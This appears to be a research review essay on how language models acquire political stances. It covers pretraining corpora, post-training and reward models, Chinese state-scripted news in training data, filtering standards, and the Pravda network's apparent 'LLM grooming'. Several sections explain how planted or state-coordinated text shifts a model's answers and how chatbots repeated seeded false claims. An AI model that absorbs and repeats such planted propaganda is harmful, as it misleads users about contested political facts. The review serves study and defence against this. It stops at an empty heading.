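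Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, one per issue, and a crude resemblance can produce a high correlation. A model that fully supported the first four policies in the table and fully opposed the last four, without distinguishing close issues from lopsided ones, would correlate with the RefinedWeb column at 0.91, which is higher than Falcon 2's real score. So the result mainly shows that the data and the models lean the same way, and is much weaker evidence that a model copies the balance of argument on each issue.

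The correlation also doesn't tie a model to its own corpus. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate with each other at 0.956. If a model correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, the lowest possible correlation between that model and Dolma 3 is

0.88 × 0.956 − √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.956²)] = 0.70,

and a value around 0.84 is more likely. Falcon 2 would therefore appear to match Dolma 3 fairly well without having trained on it. One detail does suggest a closer link: law and order has the weakest stance in most of the datasets and also in most of the models' answers. Ceron and colleagues say plainly that their results are correlations, and that changing the data might not change the models in proportion.

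Other studies cover narrower subjects. *From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) searched C4 for political content using keywords on specific topics. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' views on US Supreme Court cases with public opinion and with documents about the same disputes in the pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues cite it as finding a strong correlation with the pretraining data. The court study found no significant correlation with post-training data, even though all the models it tested had been through post-training. This is some evidence that the models' views come from pretraining, but a small post-training dataset may contain too little about abortion or voting rights for a correlation to show up.

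### If the corpora look alike, does curation matter?

The four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average across the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues conclude that different filtering strategies have had only a limited effect on the overall politics of a corpus, and that this may explain why models from different developers have similar views. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found similar views in seven of the eight models it tested in role-played political scenarios. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), those seven each averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

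This counts against the idea that a developer's ordinary filters decide which side its model takes. All of these datasets draw heavily on the same public web, and their makers were filtering for spam and poor writing, so there was little reason for one corpus to end up conservative. The datasets do differ in how strongly they lean. The highest ratio of left to right is about one and a half times the lowest, and The Pile and RefinedWeb differ from Olmo 3's data on free markets and foreign policy by more than chance would explain. The finding also can't show what would happen if a developer deliberately dropped one side's newspapers, since none of these developers did so.

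### Changing the text and keeping the model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing the pretraining data changes a model's politics. They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The models generally moved toward the politics of the added text, but most of the shifts were small. The researchers then trained each version to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better when the targets were white people or men. Each side's models were also stricter about misinformation from the other side's outlets.

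The data clearly caused the change here, because everything else stayed the same. It also matters that a small shift on a political test came with differences in an apparently unrelated task like moderation. The size of the shift is harder to apply to current systems, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards, and text added at the very end of training may have more influence than the same text mixed in from the start. Researchers have since used continued pretraining to study Chinese state news, with the same limitation.

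A more drastic change is to train a model from scratch on text that ends at a certain date. The largest such model is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, books and court decisions. If pretraining text determines a model's political views, Talkie's should match those of its period, or at least those of the people published then. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters Talkie generates tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, much like the people who wrote for print then.

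In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and the modern GPT-5.5 give moral verdicts on 12 situations adapted from old opinion polls. One came from a 1936 question about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support her. The researchers asked each of 240 people to predict one model's verdicts, then showed them how close they had come. Before and after this task, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's verdicts, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's. Participants evidently found Talkie's verdicts different from modern ones and less admirable.

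That evidence about the model's politics is indirect, since the study was designed to measure people's beliefs about the past. Yakura and colleagues point out that Talkie also differs from a modern model in style and ability. Its old-fashioned views also don't come purely from old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie can name the US president in 1936, so some later text must have leaked in. They also warn that ordinary post-training brings back modern attitudes, because it relies on answers written by modern people or models.

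Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this with their model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from digitised library books. In post-training, they accepted an example answer only if every word in it came from the historical document it was based on or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". In a test of historical knowledge, the model was worse at predicting text about events after 1913 than text about earlier ones, while a modern Llama model showed little difference. Asking TypewriterLM and a modern model the same questions about suffrage or free trade, after identical post-training, would be a much cleaner test of where stances come from than any correlation.

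### The case for post-training

Some researchers think models get their political stances mostly from post-training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues report that base models start out further right and move left after fine-tuning. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of centre, while five base models scored near the middle. He called the base model results inconclusive because those models often failed to answer the questions coherently.

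Most such comparisons have this problem. A multiple-choice question is an unusual text for a base model to continue. If the model picks options almost at random, its average score will be near the centre of any scale, whatever the slant of its training data. Ceron and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's base model took weaker stances than the finished assistant, though it leaned in the same direction.

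Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, designed a test to reduce the problem. They took seven pairs of models from seven developers, each a base model and its chat version, and gave them short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably, and in a separate prompt which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries around and read the model's preference directly from its probabilities for the two answers:

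preference = log P(A) − log P(B).

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's home country or region. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not significantly different from zero, while the chat version scored +2.91. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country, and +2.91 means about 18 to 1.

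The Qwen result is hard to explain by pretraining alone. The base model handled the format well, putting over 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers, but showed almost no preference. The other six families provide weaker evidence. Six out of seven could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Mistral's base model put 0.04% of its probability on the permitted answers, so its preference means very little. Bladon and Bent excluded one family's base model from their claim about neutrality because it behaved so differently from the others. Scores among the remaining six went as low as −0.73, which they call near-neutral, but that score amounts to odds of about two to one against China.

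Even Qwen's preference shrank to +0.84, about 2.3 to 1, when the researchers let it write a sentence or two of reasoning first. They also acknowledge that post-training may sometimes bring out a preference the base model already had but the test could not detect. In post-training, a developer might handle a preference for a country quite differently from a preference for higher taxes.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' stances changed during post-training. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models on one of two public sets of example answers. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration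 rose by 0.38, almost all of it in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, that probability barely changed, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

The same base model thus took different positions depending on which small dataset its makers chose to teach it to follow instructions. Bhatia and colleagues think the model learned neutrality from WildChat because the dataset's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the model learned its neutrality from another company's post-training, through a public dataset.

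They found that the next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the model's stances only slightly, because the two answers in a pair tend to take the same position. Still, one method raised support on climate questions by 0.27, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. When the team built pairs whose answers disagreed politically, this stage could change the model's stances too.

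Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how much control post-training can give. For politics, they took 200 American survey questions on which two partisan groups had different majority answers, reworded some of them 25 times each, and trained base models on mixtures running from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. They measured the result as

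agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's answer. After the simplest kind of training, on example answers, the Llama model's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mixture. The models also exaggerated the mixture, so that a corpus with a 70% majority produced answers that were more lopsided than 70%. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration.

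Liu and colleagues also tested questions that the training had not covered, and the answers moved in the same direction, though by less. If training on one set of issues changes a model's answers on others, the model must already associate those opinions, presumably because it saw pretraining documents in which the same people hold both. On this reading, the two sides of the dispute are describing different things. Pretraining teaches a model which positions exist and which go together, and post-training strongly influences which of them it expresses when asked.

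### Reward models bring pretraining back in

Much of post-training relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the main model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Developers usually make the reward model by further training an existing language model on people's choices between answers. It therefore has its own pretraining history, and its political leanings can affect every score it gives.

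Fulay and colleagues gave three public reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The models could have learned this from people's preferences, so the team also trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts, on subjects like science and common knowledge, and three sizes of Pythia. They removed the political content they found, about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. Even so, 11 of the 12 resulting models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

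The results vary too much by topic to be explained by left-leaning statements being true more often. The fact-trained models leaned left on labour unions and renewable energy, and right on taxation and the death penalty. Many of the statements are also about what governments ought to do, so no fact could settle them. Fulay and colleagues tested whether wording caused the bias, for instance if false statements and conservative ones both used "not" more often. A simple model that counted short word sequences showed a similar bias on only one of the four datasets.

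These results leave the cause open. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since Pythia had already been trained on The Pile, where writers who cite scientific evidence may also tend to hold certain political views. Training it to score factual statements highly could then raise its scores for those views as well. Another possible cause is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made one side's statements more natural or careful.

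Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, offer clearer evidence that reward models keep some value biases from the models they are built on. They had ten reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The researchers found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models before any post-training.

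They then trained their own reward models to see if more preference data would remove the difference. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 preference pairs substantially reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either of them and a model built on Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the team's training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

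These results weaken any argument that treats post-training as separate from pretraining. A developer who uses a reward model to correct a model's politics is partly relying on the politics of the text that the reward model was pretrained on. However, preferring "Freedom" to "Love" isn't the same as taking a position on immigration, and Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining data.

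### Which is easier to reverse?

Developers who blame left-leaning web text for their models' answers could change the corpus or try to correct the model afterwards. Post-training is far cheaper, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that it can be enough. They gave further training on example answers to 11 versions of Llama, with partisan leanings from one extreme to the other. When the examples were close to an even mix, fewer than 5,000 of them made every version even-handed, no matter how partisan it had been.

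Other methods worked less well. When the team trained on pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced set left the models close to where they had started, and moving an extreme model to the middle took a clear majority of examples from the opposing side. With some combinations that included reinforcement learning, no mixture brought certain models back to the middle. Neutral models were also easier to sway with prompts. Two kinds of prompt intended to sway the answer changed 21% and 58% of answers in models that had been neutral throughout a two-stage training, but at most 2% in models that had leaned Republican throughout.

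These leanings all came from post-training, so the experiments don't show how easily the same method would remove one that a model had absorbed over trillions of tokens of pretraining. The small shifts in Feng and colleagues' study suggest that a pretrained model's leanings are somewhat hard to change, at least by training it on more ordinary text. A correction can also spread further than its makers intend. Liu and colleagues found that partisan models passed their preferences on to smaller models trained on their answers, even when those answers contained no explicit opinion questions. Since developers now use a lot of machine-written text in late pretraining, one model's post-training can affect the data used to pretrain another.

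Fine-tuning can readily change how a model uses what it knows, but it is much less effective at teaching a whole subject that the model never encountered. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked knowledge of biological threats after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Christian and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025), which reports that safeguards built into pretraining hold up better against attack than those added later.

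If a developer's filters removed nearly everything about a wave of strikes, later training on a few thousand examples could make the model sympathetic or hostile to unions, but it would not teach the model who went on strike or what the strikers wanted. Removing only the strikers' own accounts would do less damage to the model's knowledge, because newspapers and opponents would still describe the strikers' demands, though in less friendly terms. The developer could fill some gaps by letting the model search the web, and the *Deep Ignorance* models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. But users would have to know that something was missing before thinking to look it up.

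## How does state-controlled media enter models built elsewhere?

A government can influence a model without regulating or contacting its developer, because developers train on text they can collect for free, and governments publish a great deal of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how far this has already happened, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They focus mainly on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet prints it. They believe the influence so far has been an unintended side effect of governments' efforts to persuade their own citizens.

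### State-written news in an open corpus

China's central government orders newspapers to print articles it has scripted. In earlier work, some of the same researchers identified 530,694 of these articles from 2012 to 2022, in both commercial and party newspapers. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through officially approved content. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that is derived from Common Crawl and contains 189 million Chinese documents.

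To compare two documents, the researchers listed every run of five consecutive words in each and measured the overlap. If no run repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in first document × runs in second document).

A pair counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or above, so an article and a web page with 500 runs each would have to share at least 100. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

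About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the leader or institution. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The paper reports about 41 times as many documents matching state text as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but the team identified state text by its wording and Wikipedia text by its web address. When they matched Wikipedia by wording too, the ratio fell to about 12. The second figure is fairer because it includes Wikipedia text copied to other sites.

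Most of the matched pages share only some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and they often mix several items. The researchers think the main cause of the overlap is that standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A match shows shared wording and not necessarily a shared opinion, so a critical article that quotes a party statement at length could also match. But the count misses any state influence outside the two collections, as well as anything censors deleted.

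### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so in the second study the team looked for traces of it in their models' output. Models memorise a small part of what they are trained on, mainly text that recurs often. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending:

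distance = character changes needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text.

A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. One of the phrases was a party formula about strengthening the "four consciousnesses" and achieving the "two upholds". The models did at least as well on this set as on 1,000 common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, which included the disclaimers that Chinese news sites print under their articles.

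The state phrases were also harder to guess than the other phrases, so a model was less likely to complete them without having memorised them. In a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state phrases' openings always continued the same way, compared with 44% for the other phrases.

This is good evidence that the developers trained on text containing these phrases, but it doesn't show how much of that text they used. The researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorised, so "almost 10%" is neither the share of state articles a model can recite nor the share of its training data that came from the state.

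### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The team continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 examples from one of these corpora:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
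- random Chinese documents from CulturaX of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed

The second corpus shows whether scripting matters beyond the general slant of a controlled press, and the third shows what any Chinese text would do. All versions then received the same short post-training, mostly in English, as did a base model with no added Chinese text. The team asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the base model's was more favourable to China's government. The result is a win rate:

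win rate = answers judged more favourable than the base model's / all answers compared.

After 6,400 scripted examples, the win rate was almost 80%, where 50% means no change from the base model. The win rate only compares answers with the base model's, so a model could reach 80% while criticising the government in every answer, as long as most of its answers were slightly milder. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, and favourable answers about China also became more common.

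All three corpora moved the model's answers in the Chinese government's favour, and scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on CulturaX both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described China as a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

Not every question fits this pattern. When the team asked whether local elections in China are fair, even the base model's answer was "to a certain extent", and the version trained on unscripted news produced the most critical answer.

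The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers shifted less. The team got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

The 6,400 examples had at most 512 tokens each, a tiny total of no more than 3.3 million. But the model was trained on this text last, which probably strengthened its effect, as in the earlier experiments with American partisan text. The added post-training was also much lighter than a commercial developer's, and the effect weakened when the team translated its examples into Chinese. The experiment shows that scripted news can cause such a shift, but not how large the shift is in ChatGPT or Claude.

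### Asking the same question in two languages

If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, which the team had translated into the same language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

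The team then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. Several models also gave answers more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

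The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real users, including 822 prompts to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Answers were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in that dataset began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, the user asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so some of the slanted text may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

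These comparisons can't show why the answers differ. The team acknowledges that people writing in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to propaganda. The comparisons also can't show which answer is closer to the truth, since English text has its own slant. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* objects that the paper's criteria for state influence apply equally to American narratives in English. That is a good reason not to treat English answers as neutral, but it doesn't count against the finding that scripted news changed Llama's answers. Waight and colleagues say that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models in the same way.

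The language of a question seems to affect a model's answer less than who built the model. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models' answers to 145 political questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was smaller than the one between models from China and models from elsewhere. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow the state's content rules, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. State media in the training data has a weaker effect than direct control of the developer, but it also affects models that the government doesn't control.

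### One language in two scripts

Comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese avoids some of the differences between Chinese and English. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different character codes. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, compared the two scripts to look for the effects of censorship on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

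Researchers first checked whether text from censored sites was available to developers. Of 326 Chinese government, state media and similar websites, 325 appeared in Common Crawl. This count shows how many of the sites the crawler reached, but not how many pages it collected from each or how many of those pages developers kept after filtering.

The team then asked each model to "tell me about" hundreds of subjects, including censored keywords and imprisoned dissidents, with random nouns as a control. In one pair of answers about the Uyghurs, an ethnic group in western China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority when asked in Simplified Chinese characters, but described detention camps and genocide when asked in Traditional ones.

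The overall results are less clear. Ahmed and colleagues used four measures: refusals, how opinionated the answers were, how closely they resembled censored text, and the associations between words in them. For prompts in Chinese, 17 of the 28 combinations of model and measure counted as evidence of censorship bias, including at least one for each model.

The measure based on refusals is the least convincing. The team counted any significant difference between the scripts as evidence, but the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times, against 7,850 in Simplified), the opposite of what you would expect if they had learned mainland taboos. The other measures fit the explanation better. But people in Taiwan write about Beijing differently for reasons other than censorship, and a control made of random nouns can't rule out those reasons.

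The comparison between Simplified and Traditional Chinese may also understate the influence of state media. In the Llama experiment, training on scripted news in Simplified characters shifted answers in Traditional characters too. If commercial models behave similarly, mainland text affects both sides of the comparison and narrows the gap between them.

### The pattern in 37 countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. A government that controls the press in such a country influences much of the news available in that language. The team asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

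In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in the other language. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little or were more critical in the national language. The authors suggest that competing news outlets may publish more negative news because readers want it.

This result is a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen and Tajik, have little text online, and a model might give blander answers in a language it handles poorly. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, which is evidence against a general tendency to be polite in those languages. The results also held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language,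 and with other measures of media freedom.

Press freedom is correlated with wealth, education and many other factors, so the study can't establish that state media causes the difference. According to the paper, no single study is decisive, and its case rests on all six together.

### Why blocking official websites does little

The obvious response for a developer is to block government and state media websites. The team's own figures show why this would achieve little in Chinese. They searched the web addresses in CulturaX for government domains and for a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites. These supplied 12.2% of the matched documents and 7.64% of all Chinese documents. If a developer dropped every one of them, the matched share of the remaining corpus would be

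1.64% × (1 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.0764) = 1.56%.

The developer would discard roughly 14 million documents to remove fewer than 400,000 that match. The list probably misses some official sites, so the real benefit may be somewhat greater. With a shorter list of state outlets, the developer would discard fewer documents but also remove fewer matches.

A longer blocklist would soon run into the same problem, because the matches are spread over a huge number of sites. The ten domains with the most matches supplied about 21,000 of them, or 0.7% of the total. These ten include the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading novels, none of which would be an obvious choice for a list of propaganda outlets.

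### Other options and what they cost

A developer could search the training data for the text of state media articles, wherever it appears. This needs a large collection of known state media articles, which researchers already have for China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) offers 118 million state media articles that could extend the method to other countries. The comparison takes a lot of computing power, so Waight and colleagues used only a 5% sample of CulturaX when they matched it against more than seven million articles from the state news agency Xinhua.

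Dropping every page flagged by text matching would also remove up to 24% of the documents about some leaders or institutions, including any independent reporting that quotes official statements at length. Developers could keep more by deleting only the shared passages, much as Ai2 cut recurring passages from Olmo 3's data. Removing duplicate pages isn't enough, since CulturaX still contained 3.1 million matches after deduplication.

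Neither method can restore what censors deleted. Even after the team removed the state-coordinated text from its CulturaX sample, training on the rest made Llama's answers more favourable to China's government. A developer could add independent writing in Chinese, but it would need a lot. If 24% of the documents about a leader match state text, the developer would have to double the number of documents about that leader to halve that share by addition alone. It would have to find or license that much suitable text, or repeat what it already has, and choosing the sources would also be a political decision.

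The Latvian company Tilde took a more drastic approach with Russian when it trained a model for 34 European languages, described by Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) in *TildeOpen LLM*. Tilde first blocked sites that spread Russian propaganda, including state outlets under EU sanctions, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

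Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian law punishes dissent on the topics they filtered out, with up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, so the surviving text doesn't reflect what Russians would freely write. That is a good reason to distrust its balance of opinion. But a topic filter can't separate pro-Kremlin text from dissent, so it will also have removed some of the dissent that did get published. The researchers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They did not test the model for political bias, so it is unknown whether the filter worked.

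Instead of changing the corpus, a developer could train the model to answer consistently across languages, or translate each question into English behind the scenes. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the most visible symptom, the difference between languages, without removing the influence of powerful institutions. Users writing in Chinese would then get whatever slant the English answers have.

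### Deliberate seeding and the Pravda network

The Chinese articles were written for human readers, but a pro-Russian network of websites may have been built with the aim of influencing AI models. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network, which had more than 190 sites spreading propaganda in several languages. Investigators now usually call it the Pravda network. According to reports summarised by Bergmanis and colleagues, it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models more than to reach people, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". This purpose is inferred from how the network behaves.

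In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. That is worrying, but the figure only covers questions about stories the network has promoted, and most ordinary questions about Ukraine don't concern those stories.

Academic critics reply that gaps in the available sources explain such results better than successful manipulation of the models does. Reputable outlets may never have mentioned an obscure false story, so a chatbot that searches for it will find mainly pages published by whoever invented it. On this view, the chatbot would do much better on a well-reported subject, however many articles the network published about it.

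The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist will have most success where nobody else has written anything, but they suggest different remedies. If the main problem is seeding, developers should block the network. If it is a lack of reliable sources, publishing accurate accounts that a chatbot can find will help more than blocking.

The share of false answers also doesn't show whether the claims came from training or from retrieval. *LLMs as information warriors* (2024) tested three chatbots connected to search engines with 28 prompts about Kremlin narratives, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Google replaced the model behind its chatbot between the two tests, so any change in that chatbot's answers could have come from the new model or from different search results.

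Besides turning off search, researchers could test claims that first appeared after a model's training ended, which it could only have found by searching.

Most of the network's recent stories seem more likely to reach chatbots through retrieval than through training data. A chatbot that searches the web can find a new article within days, but a model can learn from it in training only after a developer has collected and filtered it. Common Crawl gives low priority to sites that few others link to, and developers remove many near-copies. Even if all 3.6 million articles entered a single crawl of three billion pages, they would make up only 0.12% of it.

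That small share could still affect a model through training. The network's articles could make up most of a corpus's coverage of an invented event, and the Llama experiment shows that a few thousand documents can shift a model under favourable conditions. The network has also found ways around its lack of reputable links. In a 2025 report cited by Bergmanis and colleagues, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates disinformation, said that Wikipedia and language models had cited the network's sites. A Wikipedia citation can lead crawlers and readers to a site they would otherwise miss.

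Blocking domains is more useful against this network than against Chinese state text, because much of the network's material is still on its own domains. Tilde excluded those domains from its training data, and a chatbot developer could also exclude them from search results without retraining the model. Neither step would block copies on other sites, and the network can register new domains.

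## What must Chinese developers leave out of their training data?

Chinese developers choose their training data under political rules, whereas developers elsewhere take in state-written news by accident. Regulators have published the rules in detail, including how many items a company must check. Outsiders can't see what companies reject because of the rules, so the evidence about the rules' effect comes from tests of finished models.

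### From general rules to a checklist

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it there. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. For pretraining, Article 7 requires lawful sources and efforts to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", but doesn't list political content to remove. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under Article 19, its provider must explain the sources of its training data to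 inspectors who ask.

The Measures specify what a chatbot must not write, but not what a company must delete from its training corpus. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied that detail in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Companies that register a service should assess it against these requirements and submit a report signed by senior managers.

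The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, followed under the same title on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day.

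The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but companies have a strong reason to comply because they must register before launching a public service. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. Regulators also check what companies do with their data. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* quotes an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. However, CSET, the American research centre that translated the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

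### Testing a source against the 5% limit

Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the company must check a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy information". If more than 5% of the content contains any, the company must not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the data again and must not train on the source if the share is above 5%. It can do these checks by hand, with keywords or with a classifier.

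Twenty-nine kinds of risk count towards the limit. Nine concern discrimination, and twelve concern commercial violations and personal rights, such as copyright and defamation. The other eight come under the heading of violating core socialist values:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
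- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

Many countries restrict some of the content on the list. "Harming the national image" is a much broader category. The list doesn't define the phrase, and an accurate article about a famine could fit it.

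Suppose a company wants to use a Taiwanese news site with 200,000 articles. It samples 400 and flags 24, mostly for harming the national image:

24 / 400 = 6%.

This is over the limit, so the company must leave out the whole site. If the sample is representative, the company loses 188,000 acceptable articles, on subjects like football and the weather, to avoid 12,000 unacceptable ones. If only 20 articles had been flagged, the site would have been at exactly 5%, and the company could have collected it and filtered out the offending pages. The limit can therefore keep an outlet that often covers forbidden subjects out of the corpus entirely, while an outlet that covers them occasionally loses only those articles.

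The result also depends on the sample size, which the standard lets the company choose for this check. A site where 6% of articles break the rules would pass 44% of the time with a sample of 100, nearly a quarter of the time with 400, and less than 1% of the time with 4,000. The second check makes a mistake less likely, since such a site would pass both checks only about one time in 18 with independent samples of 400.

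### Filtering and mixing what remains

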